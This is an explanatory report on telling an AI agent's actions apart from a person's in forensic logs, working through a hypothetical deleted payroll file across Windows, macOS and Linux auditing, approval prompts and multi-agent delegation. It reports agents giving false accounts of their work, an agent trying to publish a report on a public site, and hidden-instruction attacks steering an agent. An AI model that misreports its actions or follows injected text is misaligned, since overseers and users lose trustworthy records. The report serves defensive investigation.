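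A program can also disclaim responsibility for a program it launches, which then becomes its own responsible process. Apple's debugger does this through an undocumented setting. A harness that did the same would not appear as the responsible process, but the record of parent processes would still lead back to it.

### Endpoint Security

Apple's replacement for OpenBSM is Endpoint Security, an interface that sends events to approved security programs as they happen. It doesn't keep a log, so if no program was listening at 14:02, there is nothing to look up afterwards.

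Few programs can receive Endpoint Security events, because a program needs an entitlement from Apple, root privileges (full administrative control) and access to the whole disk, according to Objective-See, a non-profit that makes Mac security tools. Since macOS 13, Apple has included a command called eslogger that prints these events, though it warns people not to rely on the output format. Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled*, guidance for macOS 14, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it recommends the old audit system on the grounds that no other such logging is built into macOS and that Endpoint Security tools come from other companies. In practice, a company would use endpoint detection software.

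That software receives a good description of each process. Apple's *es_process_t* lists the fields, which include:

- the program's path and start time
- its current parent and its original parent, which can differ if the original parent has exited
- the responsible process
- the terminal to which the process belongs, if any
- the signing ID and team ID, which identify the program and the developer who signed it
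- an audit token, which identifies the process and its user

The audit token provides several user IDs, a session ID, a process ID and a version number for that process ID, according to the docs.rs page for the programming library *endpoint-sec 0.6.0*. The version number helps to tell apart two processes that used the same ID at different times. The audit token is unrelated to the tokens that let agents into online services.

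None of these fields records whether an AI model is choosing the actions. The team ID comes closest because it could connect a process to a company that makes agents, and renaming the program doesn't change it. But a signature describes the program file, and an agent written as a Python script runs inside the Python interpreter, so the fields describe Python instead of the agent.

Apple's *Event Types* includes events for starting a program, with its arguments, and for opening, renaming and deleting a file. If Maya's command-line agent deleted the spreadsheet with rm, the standard Unix command for deleting files, a security product might store something like this (the values are invented, and the product has looked up the names):

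```
event         unlink (file deletion), 14:02:11
file          /Users/maya/Documents/payroll.xlsx
program       /bin/rm, signed by Apple
user          501 (maya)
parent        /bin/zsh
responsible   Terminal
terminal      /dev/ttys001
```

If Maya had typed the command in another Terminal window, the record would have the same user, program, parent and responsible process. Only the terminal and the identifiers assigned to each process would differ. To find the harness, an investigator would have to look up the event that recorded zsh starting and see which process started it.

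macOS gained a way to record the upload more recently. In March 2026, Wardle worked out that two undocumented events in macOS 26.4 report outgoing network connections (*Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?*). When Wardle ran curl to contact Google, the events recorded curl's path, user ID 501, and the server's name and address. This is a better record for Maya's case than the Windows equivalent, event 5156, which has no user field. When a connection goes through a system service that looks up server names, the second event can identify the program that made the original request. Wardle did not use the events in a released product because Apple hadn't documented them.

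### Clicks and Apple Events

An agent that operates the screen on a Mac needs permission to control other apps. According to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, the user gets an alert and must grant this permission in the system settings. The grant leaves evidence that the agent *could* click in the Finder. If the agent then deletes the spreadsheet there, Endpoint Security reports that the Finder moved a file to the Trash under Maya's user ID, with the Finder as the responsible process.

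macOS has slightly better information about simulated input than Windows does. The Windows flag shows that some program injected a keystroke. A Mac input event has a field for the process ID of the program that posted it, so a security tool watching input as it arrives could tell the agent from Maya's dictation software. Apple's list of Endpoint Security events includes none for clicks, however, and the unified log doesn't normally keep one. Like its Windows counterpart, the Mac's accessibility interface can also press a button without creating a click at all.

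An agent can also act through other apps by sending Apple Events, which wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* defines as a way for Mac programs to communicate with each other. For example, an agent can tell the Finder to delete a file or Mail to send a message. Before a program first controls another app this way, macOS asks the user for permission. The unified log may record the permission check with both apps' names, but not necessarily the command itself.

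There is a lucky exception. Agents often send Apple Events with osascript, a command that runs scripts. If the harness puts the whole script on the command line, Endpoint Security includes it among the arguments when osascript starts. An investigator could then read the instruction to delete payroll.xlsx two seconds before the Finder carried it out. An agent that sends the event directly leaves no such copy. (Apple's published list omits some newer events, so the absence of an Apple Events type from it isn't conclusive.)

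### Apple's response to AI agents

Apple has responded to agents mainly by changing permissions. In October 2026, it announced more controls on Full Disk Access, the permission that lets an app read almost everything on a Mac. In the announcement, reproduced in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026), Apple warns that the risks of such access will grow as agents become more capable and autonomous.

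Heer connects it to a dispute over Muse, an agent made by Meta. Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read and uploaded a database of private messages without permission. Heer found the sequence of events confusing. Johnson, a developer who tried to reproduce it, concluded that if the upload happened, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access. Endpoint Security has had an event for permission changes since macOS 15.4. If a security program on Aten's Mac had stored those events, they should have shown when the access was granted and withdrawn. Stored file-opening events could have shown whether Muse read the database.

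The new controls appeared in November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Users can limit an app to particular folders or to controlling particular apps, and can make it ask every time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, notes that permissions users have already granted remain valid, so an agent that Maya approved last year keeps its permissions. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, regrets that there is still no read-only option, which would have allowed Maya to let the agent sort through her payroll files without being able to delete them.

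The beta also shows an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another through a new permission called System & App Protection Override. It is the closest thing to an agent mark that Apple has announced, and Maya might have noticed it at 14:02. But it also appears for window managers and remote desktop tools. Gruber, a writer on Apple quoted by Tsai (2026) in *System & App Protection Override*, expects an always-on indicator to make unusual activity easier to miss. A hidden setting can turn it off. Apple hasn't said whether the indicator leaves any record, and in settings it still describes the separate Accessibility permission as letting apps "control apps as if they were you".

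According to Apple, an organisation can use Endpoint Security in macOS 27 to control which programs may run on the Macs it supervises, so it can block a particular agent. Apple does not appear to have announced a separate identity or log field for the actions of agents that are allowed to run.

### The Linux login ID

The Linux kernel can produce audit records, and a background service called auditd usually writes them to a file that only administrators can read. Red Hat Enterprise Linux normally installs and runs auditd by default, while Ubuntu and Debian leave that to the administrator. Even where auditd is running, the default log covers things like sign-ins and the use of administrator rights. It doesn't cover ordinary file deletions until someone adds a rule such as this one:

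```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S unlink,unlinkat,rename,renameat,renameat2
   -F dir=/home/maya/Documents -k maya-docs
```

The rule goes on one line in the rules file. It makes the kernel write a record whenever a 64-bit program finishes one of the listed system calls anywhere inside Maya's Documents folder. These calls delete or rename files. The last part of the rule is a label for finding the records later. Fedora has shipped a default rule that turns off system-call records, and a program started while that default was in force must be restarted before its calls can be recorded.

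When the agent deletes the spreadsheet with rm, the log gains a group of records like these, shortened and with invented values:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796306531.412:8123): syscall=263 success=yes
  ppid=5120 pid=5127 auid=1000 uid=1000 tty=(none) ses=3
  comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm"
  subj=unconfined_u:unconfined_r:unconfined_t:s0 key="maya-docs"
type=PATH msg=audit(1796306531.412:8123): name="payroll.xlsx"
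  nametype=DELETE
```

The number 8123 links the two records. System call 263 is unlinkat, which deletes a file, and the long number before 8123 is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. An investigator can confirm the deletion and the file name without having to match handle IDs, as they would on Windows.

The uid field is the user ID the process runs under. The auid field, or login user ID, shows who signed in. Linux normally sets it once, at sign-in, and every later process inherits it. If Maya runs a command as root with sudo, uid changes to 0 while auid stays at 1000. Administrators like auid because it links actions taken under a shared root account to a person.

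For the same reason, the auid attributes the agent's actions to Maya. The harness, its shell and rm all have her auid, 1000. If the agent has permission to use sudo, even its actions as root are recorded under that auid.

The empty tty field is weak evidence that nobody typed the command. A shell in a terminal window would have a terminal listed there, but an agent started from a terminal may keep that terminal, and Maya's file manager also has an empty tty field.

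Some actions lose the login ID. If an agent with administrator rights uses systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, to delete the file, systemd starts a new process that doesn't descend from Maya's sign-in. The new process's auid is 4294967295, which means "unset". Many published audit rules skip processes with an unset auid to avoid filling the log with background services. They would miss this deletion, so the rule above has no such filter.

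### Giving a Linux agent its own name

Linux has several features that could distinguish the agent's actions from Maya's. Nobody designed them for AI agents, and only some appear in the audit log.

| Remedy | Availability | What the audit log gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated user, started with sudo | Available | The agent's uid and the person's auid |
| Dedicated user, run as a system service | Available | The agent's uid, usually with no auid |
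| systemd unit or control group | Available | The start of a system service, but no unit name on its file actions |
| SELinux label | Available where SELinux is in use | The label, in each system-call record |
| Landlock | Audit records since Linux 6.15 | Refused actions only |
| Audit container identifier | Proposed | Would add a number for each container |

A dedicated user works better on Linux than the agent account does on Windows, provided that Maya starts the agent herself. Suppose an administrator creates the user agent01, with uid 1001, and lets Maya start the harness as that user with sudo. The deletion record then has these fields:

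```
auid=1000 uid=1001
```

The agent acted, and it was running on behalf of Maya's sign-in. On Windows, an investigator needs a separate list to find out whose agent agent01 was. (macOS also keeps an audit user ID apart from the user ID that a process acts under, so the same arrangement should leave both names in Endpoint Security events.)

The method suits a coding agent better than one that works by clicking, because anything agent01 did by clicking in Maya's desktop session would still appear under uid 1000.

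A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, for example to limit their memory. systemd puts each service in its own group, so a company could run each agent session as a separate unit with a name like agent-7c4f. systemd's journal attaches the unit's name to every message that the agent's programs write, and those programs can't change it. But deleting a file doesn't write a message to the journal, and the audit record of the deletion has no field for the unit, though security tools based on eBPF can read the control group. An agent running as Maya could also use her own copy of systemd to start a command in a different unit, so the unit name is a convenient way to label a session but isn't enough on its own to reliably identify everything the agent runs.

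SELinux comes closest to the mark that Microsoft has proposed for Windows. It is a security system that gives every process a label and uses the labels to decide what the process may do. The label is the subj field in the record above. On a typical Fedora desktop, both Maya's programs and her agent's have the type unconfined_t, so the field doesn't help. An administrator can write a policy that changes the type when the harness starts:

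```
type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
```

This line means that when an unconfined process runs a file marked agent_exec_t, the new process gets the type agent_t. A working policy also needs rules that permit the change. The agent's shells and tools inherit the type, the kernel copies it into each audit record, and an audit rule can use the type to select only these processes. The policy can still give the agent broad permissions, but it has to stop the agent from switching back to unconfined_t.

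Container tools can provide a label without a custom policy. On Fedora, Podman normally gives each container the type container_t and its own pair of category numbers. Two agent sessions in separate containers would therefore have different labels, so the log could distinguish them even when their login ID is the same. Podman also starts containers as descendants of the user's own process, so auid remains Maya's. Docker usually starts them from a background service, which leaves auid unset, so the log may not connect the agent to a person at all.

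Ubuntu uses AppArmor where Fedora uses SELinux. AppArmor works with named profiles, and on recent kernels the profile's name can appear in the same field.

None of these labels shows why the agent deleted the file, which was Zhang's objection to auditd.

With Landlock, a program can restrict itself and its descendants without administrator rights. A harness could use it to let the agent read Documents but not delete anything there. Since version 6.15, released in May 2025, Linux can write an audit record when Landlock refuses an action. The record gives the reason for the refusal and an identifier for the sandbox, and a related record names the program that created the sandbox. These records would be good evidence of an attempted deletion, but if the harness had allowed deletions, Landlock would record nothing. By default, Landlock also stops logging refusals once a sandboxed process starts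 a different program, as a harness does whenever it runs rm, so the developer has to turn on logging for those programs.

The audit container identifier would have been the neatest solution. Briggs, a Red Hat engineer, began posting patches for it in 2018. A container manager would assign a number to a process, the process's descendants would inherit it, and the kernel would add it to the audit records of them all. A program that launches agents could have used the same mechanism to number each session. The patches went through many revisions and do not appear to have entered the standard kernel.

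### The same deletion on three systems

The table compares what the three systems would record if Maya's agent ran in her session without a separate account or label.

| | Windows | macOS | Linux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By default | Maya's sign-in | Maya's sign-in, and perhaps a check on reading Documents | Maya's sign-in |
| What a company must add | Audit settings and a marked folder | Usually endpoint detection software | Audit rules, and auditd on some distributions |
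| Deletion by shell command | Maya, PowerShell | Maya, rm, and the responsible app | Maya as uid and auid, rm |
| Deletion by clicking | Maya, explorer.exe | Maya, Finder | Maya, the file manager |
| Best available way to name the agent | Separate agent account | Separate account, or the responsible app for a desktop agent | Dedicated user started with sudo, or an SELinux label |

For an agent that runs commands, a well-configured Linux computer provides the best attribution today, because one record can contain the person, the agent's user account and a label for the session. This requires an administrator who can write the audit rules, and few people who install an agent on their own laptop will write them. The Mac needs less configuration once a company has bought security software, and it identifies a desktop agent well. When an agent clicks in Maya's own session, all three systems attribute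 the action to Maya and her file manager.

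## Whether the recorded actor is the one who caused the action

The four designs record different names, and those names prove different things. "Who deleted the spreadsheet?" can be a question about execution, authorisation or cause. Execution is which program deleted the file and under which account. Authorisation is who permitted the deletion, whether by giving access to the folder, setting a rule in advance or clicking "yes" in a prompt. Cause is whose words or data led to the deletion.

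With ordinary software, the answer to all three questions is usually the same person. South points out that clicking a button or choosing from a menu clearly shows what the user intends, whereas an agent has to infer it from free text, documents and images. According to Nian and colleagues, recent research on delegation deals with who is permitted to act, but tracing an outcome back through several agents to whoever caused it remains largely unsolved.

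### Four versions of the deletion

Suppose that the same PowerShell command uploads and deletes Maya's spreadsheet in each of these cases:

- She ordered it. She told the agent to send the file to the outside server and then delete it, so she both authorised and caused the deletion.
- She approved it unread. She asked only for a tidy folder, and the agent proposed the command, having mistaken the outside server for a backup. She clicked "yes" without looking. She authorised the deletion, but the idea came from the model.
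- A document contained hidden instructions. The agent read them while tidying and obeyed. Maya had given it access to the folder, but whoever wrote the text caused the deletion.
- She did it herself. She typed the command in her own PowerShell window and told her employer that the agent must have done it.

With full auditing, the designs would leave these records:

| Design | She ordered it | She approved it unread | Hidden instructions | She did it herself |
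| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate account | agent01 | agent01 | agent01 | maya |
| Mark in her session | maya, marked | maya, marked | maya, marked | maya, unmarked |
| Inference from process ancestry | agent.exe started PowerShell | agent.exe started PowerShell | agent.exe started PowerShell | explorer.exe started PowerShell |
| Sealed record of the agent's work | Her order, then the tool call | Her request to tidy, the tool call and perhaps her approval | The document's text, then the tool call | No entry for the deletion |

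The first three designs separate Maya's own command from the agent's, but they can't distinguish the three agent cases because they record only execution. To distinguish those cases, an investigator needs the text that went into the model, either from a sealed record or from a tracing tool that captures the model's messages. The tracing tool might still miss Maya's approval, since the harness can handle her click without passing it to the model.

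### Hidden instructions as a cause

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains hidden instructions as a way around authorisation. A model treats all the text it receives as equally authoritative, whatever its source. Someone who can get text into a document that Maya's agent will read can therefore make the agent act with Maya's permissions. Her log would be accurate but would not name the attacker.

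Ordinary mistakes seem to be more common, however. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Injected instructions played a part in 21, while in 130 the model did something the user hadn't wanted, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive. People choose which incidents to report, so these aren't reliable rates, but an investigator should seriously consider a mistake as the explanation even when data has left the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, and Anthropic mentions no attacker.

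Hidden instructions are also a more plausible explanation for some agents than for others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned a test of 72 attacks, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models running with automated checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against a current one might do better. An investigator needs to know which model and settings Maya was using before giving much weight to either explanation.

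Even a complete transcript may not show what caused the deletion. It would show that the agent read the document before issuing the command, but as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did, not what it relied on. If Maya had also asked the agent to clear out old payroll files, it might have deleted the spreadsheet even if it had never read the document.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence too. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

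### Blaming the wrong party

Maya may get the blame for what her agent did unless the agent has a separate account or its actions are marked. Either measure makes it easier for her to prove her innocence, but it also gives a dishonest user a new way to hide their own actions.

In the fourth case above, the separate account exposes her lie, because the log names maya and the agent was working as agent01. She could hide her role better by taking control of the agent's desktop and deleting the file there, since the log would probably name the agent. Under the marking design, she could type the command into a terminal that the harness had started, and the shell would carry the agent's mark.

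She could also write the hidden instructions herself, leave the document in the folder and ask the agent to tidy up. All four designs would then produce the same records as a real attack. The best evidence against her would be the document's history. If someone had set up auditing for the folder, event 4663 might show her account writing to the document that morning.

### Two meanings of non-repudiation

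Microsoft uses "non-repudiation" for its goal of telling an agent's actions from a user's, but the word has an older meaning. NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions in its glossary entry *non-repudiation*. Under the one from its digital signature standard, a third party must be able to verify that data came from the holder of a particular private key. A broader one is protection against a person who falsely denies having performed an action.

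A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* contrasts this with a message authentication code, where both sides hold the same key and the recipient could have forged the message. The log with erased keys that Schneier and Kelsey designed has this limitation, because the server that checks the tags can also make them. If Maya's employer ran the server, the log could reassure the employer, but it wouldn't convince an outsider who suspected the employer of framing her.

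McCullagh and Caelli (2000) argued in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* that checking a digital signature establishes which key made it, not who used the key, because malicious software could steal a key from its owner's computer. Agents make this an everyday problem. If Maya keeps her private key on her laptop and her agent runs under her account, the agent may be able to sign as her without stealing the key.

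Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish key-holder non-repudiation from intent non-repudiation. The first proves that the holder of a key made a signature, and existing tools achieve it reliably. The second would also prove that a person understood and meant the specific result. They consider this an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. A model made choices between the task Maya approved and the command that ran, and those choices left no cryptographic trace.

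Microsoft's version requires neither a key nor proof of intent. It would make it easier for Maya to deny that she took the agent's actions, whereas a signature makes it harder for her to deny her own.

With auditing on, a separate account comes close to Microsoft's standard. It doesn't meet the signature standard, because the agent signs nothing. An outsider would have to trust Windows and the administrator, who may work for the company accusing Maya.

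A mark only partly meets Microsoft's standard, since it can identify an action as the agent's, but an unmarked action could still be the agent's too. Entra's signature on a token for online services would let a third party confirm that Entra had issued a token naming both Maya and the agent, but the signature doesn't cover the deletion.

An agent could instead sign each action with its own key, stored where neither Maya nor an administrator could use it. This would meet the key-holder standard, but it would not prove what caused the action, because the signature would be equally valid if the agent were following a hidden instruction.

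### What an approval proves

An approval seems like a way to identify who caused an action, because it ties a person to that action. Surapani and colleagues suggest involving a person in consequential actions, and Microsoft wants users to approve every action an agent takes. The broader NIST definition includes approving information among the actions a person might falsely deny.

On this view, Maya's click makes the deletion hers. The prompt displayed the command and gave her the chance to stop it. If she didn't read it, that was her choice, as it is when someone signs a contract unread. (Whether the law would agree is a separate matter.)

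A click on an approval prompt carries little information if the user would have approved almost anything. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of those commands were probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while the software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

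A short calculation shows how little such an approval proves. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that Maya wanted the deletion. If she wanted it, assume she would certainly have approved it. If she didn't, she would have approved it with probability *a*. After learning that she approved, the investigator should put the probability that she wanted it at:

```
P = 1 / (1 + a)
```

The testers' average *a* is 0.864, which makes P 54%, barely more than the 50% the investigator started with. Late in a long session, *a* is about 0.95 and P falls to 51%.

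These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Maya would with her payroll files. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing such prompts with automated checks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found more caution among people outside the software industry who supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. When they had to approve each action, 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked it to. Using that rate for *a* gives a P of 74%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which may have helped, and some participants may have been happy to have the timesheet deleted.

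Surveys also suggest that people vary widely in how carefully they review agents' requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes. Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, so many might have trouble showing later what they had approved.

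Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help, because it usually shows a command and not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command that triggers a malicious script, which reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's settings. If Maya's prompt had shown only the command to run tidy.ps1, she could have read every word without learning that the script would delete the spreadsheet.

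Some approvals are more informative than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. If Maya had accepted a plan that listed "delete payroll.xlsx", her approval would therefore be much better evidence than one click among dozens. This is a reason not to ask about every action, as Microsoft's goal would require, because each extra prompt makes the others less informative.

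Often no one clicks to approve an individual action. In Yan's experiment, some participants had set a rule in advance that allowed a whole category of actions, and 15 unrequested actions ran under such rules without a prompt. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began to make automated review the default, so a classifier now makes many decisions that a person used to make. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, so it was a better safeguard than the testers. But a record marked "approved" is ambiguous unless it also shows whether a person, a standing rule or a classifier gave the approval.

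Maya's approval is still good evidence that she authorised the deletion, even though she didn't read the request, because she could have refused it. Her approval is weak evidence that she wanted the file deleted, and no evidence that the deletion was her idea.

### When agents pass work to other agents

All this becomes harder when several agents share a task. Suppose Maya's agent passes the tidying to a second agent on a company server, which asks a third, run by the storage provider, to remove duplicates. The third agent deletes the online copy of the payroll spreadsheet. Surapani and colleagues identify three problems that an investigator would face:

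- Correlation: the investigator has to match events from agents that run at the same time, belong to different organisations and keep logs in different formats. The laptop's log might have session 7c4f, while the storage provider's has only a request number of its own.
- Context preservation: Maya's original task and its limits have to reach the last agent, but those in between may shorten or drop them. "Tidy my folder, but keep anything to do with payroll" could arrive as "remove duplicates".
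- Temporal reconstruction: every log along the way has to survive, stay consistent with the others and remain searchable until someone investigates. If one computer's clock is slow, the deletion may seem to come before the request. If the company server keeps its logs for only a week, the middle of the story may be missing.

Even a single agent can lose context. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instructions were no longer in the model's context. This can happen when the harness condenses a long session to save space.

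Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for an action with valid credentials but no trail back to a task that a person authorised. They consider it more dangerous than an action without credentials because it looks legitimate. They discuss the Human Delegation Provenance protocol as one remedy. It records the person's authorisation when the session starts, and each agent adds a signed entry when it passes the work on. A nested actor claim can also list the agents involved. If Maya's original request were preserved, an investigator could compare it with the deletion, but valid signatures wouldn't show whether the request justified the deletion.

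Few organisations seem able to follow such a trail reliably. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, carried out the survey in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which commissioned it, sells identity management products and so benefits if companies think they have a problem. The figure also depends on organisations' own assessments. A news report, *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, describes the 28% as able to trace agents to "an initiating system or human". Under that wording, a company could count actions it had traced only to a scheduled job, so the share that could name a person might be lower.

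Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. This goes too far, because the survey counted organisations, not deployments. A company that can trace its agents in all but one environment would still fall outside the 28%.

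## How an investigator separates agent from person after an incident

Suppose Maya's manager notices at 16:30 that the payroll spreadsheet is missing and calls in an investigator. Some of the evidence lasts only minutes or hours, so the investigator should save that first, before interpreting anything.

### Saving the evidence

An investigator captures the laptop's memory first, because a restart erases it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of three programs that run AI models on a person's own computer, points out that memory can hold prompts that never reach the disk. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports recovering deleted data from both memory and disk, and finding traces of the app in the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

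An investigator should avoid opening the agent to see what it did, because starting it can destroy its history. Claude Code deletes transcripts more than 30 days old each time it starts, according to *Cleanup & Retention*, an unofficial guide by brewpirate. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deletes its runtime logs after one day. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued OpenClaw's traces by reading its code, running it on Debian Linux and comparing copies of the disk from before and after each action.

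| Trace | How long it lasts by default |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts held only in memory | At most until the computer restarts |
| OpenClaw's list of tasks given to subagents | About an hour, or less |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | 24 hours, then until the next clean-up, usually at startup |
| Claude Code's transcripts | 30 days, then until the next start |
| OpenClaw's transcripts | They survive when the user deletes the conversation |

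In the last case, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and drops it from an index, so an investigator can still read it. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long these files stay on disk.

The investigator hashes each copy and records everyone who handles it, as with any digital evidence. The model is harder to preserve. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that the provider may change it after the incident, and calls for a way to attest which version was running. Until one exists, the investigator can do little more than note the version named in the transcript.

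### Finding the time and the process

If Maya's company had turned on file auditing, the deletion event gives the time as 14:02:11. This is the record most likely to be missing. Without it, and unless the online storage service logged a matching deletion, the investigator may know only that the file disappeared between the last time someone opened it and 16:30.

The investigator can correct for clocks that disagree by finding one action that appears in two records, such as the start of PowerShell, and measuring the difference between its timestamps.

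The investigator next follows the process ancestry from PowerShell back to agent.exe. The chain breaks most easily when the agent worked through a program that was already running. It may also end at a virtual machine. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) notes that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs in a small virtual machine on the user's computer.

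Even an unbroken chain can be long. In *Lab Notes* (2026), a security blogger reports that one simple request led Claude Code to run 97 commands. An investigator who knows when the deletion happened can go straight to the few commands run around that time.

### Matching the process to the transcript

Claude Code's transcripts on Windows contain most of what the investigator needs for this step. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* lists the useful fields in an agent's response, including the time, session, working folder, model and any tool call. Another field identifies the message the agent was responding to. If Maya's agent kept similar records, the investigator could start at the PowerShell command and work back to her request, reading everything the agent received in between.

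OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier that appears again in the result and in the runtime log. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the log, since a call that appears only in the log may mean that someone edited the transcript. With a log that lasts only a day, the investigator has to compare them quickly.

When OpenClaw passes work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instruction as a message from the user. An investigator who read only that file could conclude that Maya had asked for the deletion. The transcript can also contain reasoning and tool details that never appeared on her screen, so an entry doesn't prove that she knew what it describes.

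Claude Code's saved file versions can also mislead an investigator. Pearce explains in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that they cover changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made through shell commands or by the user. If the saved versions don't show the spreadsheet's deletion, Maya could have deleted the file, or the agent could have deleted it with a shell command.

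The investigator can get the model provider's copy of the conversation only if the provider still has it and agrees to share it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out a worse problem for outside victims: a service under attack can see the harmful actions but not which company's model, session or customer account was behind them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately found unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

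Provider records might also contain more of the model's reasoning than the laptop does. Gruber and Hilgert found that the makers of some leading models return only a summary of this reasoning and an encrypted version that the investigator can't read.

Repeating Maya's request to the agent could show that it is capable of deleting the spreadsheet, but not that it did so at 14:02. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they held constant every setting they controlled. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a list of periodic tasks.

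### Checking for human input

The investigator then looks for signs that a person was involved at the time. If the laptop's screen was locked, Maya wasn't typing on it. If the agent was set to approve its own commands, nobody needed to click "yes". Microsoft Defender can show this setting for the local agents it discovers, according to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026).

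A person can also instruct the agent remotely. OpenClaw accepts requests through chat applications, and messages from Telegram arrive with the sender's name, account number and the time. Maya could therefore have ordered the deletion from her phone while she was in a meeting. OpenClaw's record of scheduled jobs can also show actions that no recent message requested.

Clicks and keystrokes are the evidence most likely to be missing, because the standard logs don't record them. The investigator may have to rely on what Maya and her colleagues remember.

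### Stating a confidence level

Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, scores events in Defender's data by how likely it is that an agent caused them. An action by the agent's own program scores 90 to 100. An event scores 50 to 79 if an ordinary program, such as Word or the file manager, handled a file soon after the agent read it and in the same session. Events with weaker signs of an agent score 30 to 49.

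The method is useful for sorting thousands of events, but the company gives no error rates, so a score of 90 doesn't mean 90% of such attributions are right. The middle band is especially doubtful, because if Maya deleted a file by hand a minute after her agent read it, her action would also fit that band's description.

A low score doesn't prove that a person acted, either. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that in many attacks, AI use leaves nothing visible in the security records.

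Gruber and Hilgert instead classify actions by origin: directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. These categories describe Maya's request to tidy a folder better than a score does. But none of them clearly covers a hidden instruction from an outsider, so an investigator would have to add a category for it.

Because execution and cause are different questions, each needs its own confidence level. In the version of Maya's case with a hidden instruction, a sensible finding might be:

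- High confidence that agent session 7c4f ran the command, because the process records and the transcript agree.
- Moderate confidence that text in a document caused it, because the agent read that text just beforehand.
- No conclusion about whether Maya knew the text was there.

### Three incidents

*Codex Red*, from the security company Huntress, describes a case in which the transcript was essential. In March 2026, a developer complained to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that the fans on a Linux computer were very loud. The cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an intruder. Codex's suggested fix quietened the fans but left the miner running. Later that day, the developer installed Huntress' monitoring software.

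The software flagged commands from both Codex and the intruders. Codex's commands looked suspicious because it was checking local services and trying to remove malware. Huntress' analysts read Codex's session and chat logs to work out which commands were the developer's. They could not determine how the intruders first got in, because the monitoring started too late. They also had to trust files on a computer where intruders were active.

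Such false alarms aren't unusual. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sophos detected a coding agent's browser tool opening saved browser data, almost certainly on the user's behalf. Sophos' detection rule flagged this as credential theft, and Sophos thought this was appropriate.

Elastic had a harder case in July 2026, on a developer's Mac. Its security software recorded shells running under Claude Code as they signed in to a web application, made a service on the Mac reachable from the internet, and installed background programs to keep it reachable. Claude Code was running with an option that reduces permission requests. The developer could have been using the agent to manage a private dashboard remotely, but the records could also fit something more serious.

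Elastic left the question open and advises investigators to write down both interpretations when the evidence supports them. Its records lacked the full text of one important command, so it had to reconstruct the command's probable form. The process ancestry was clear but couldn't show what the developer had asked for, which the session's transcript might have shown.

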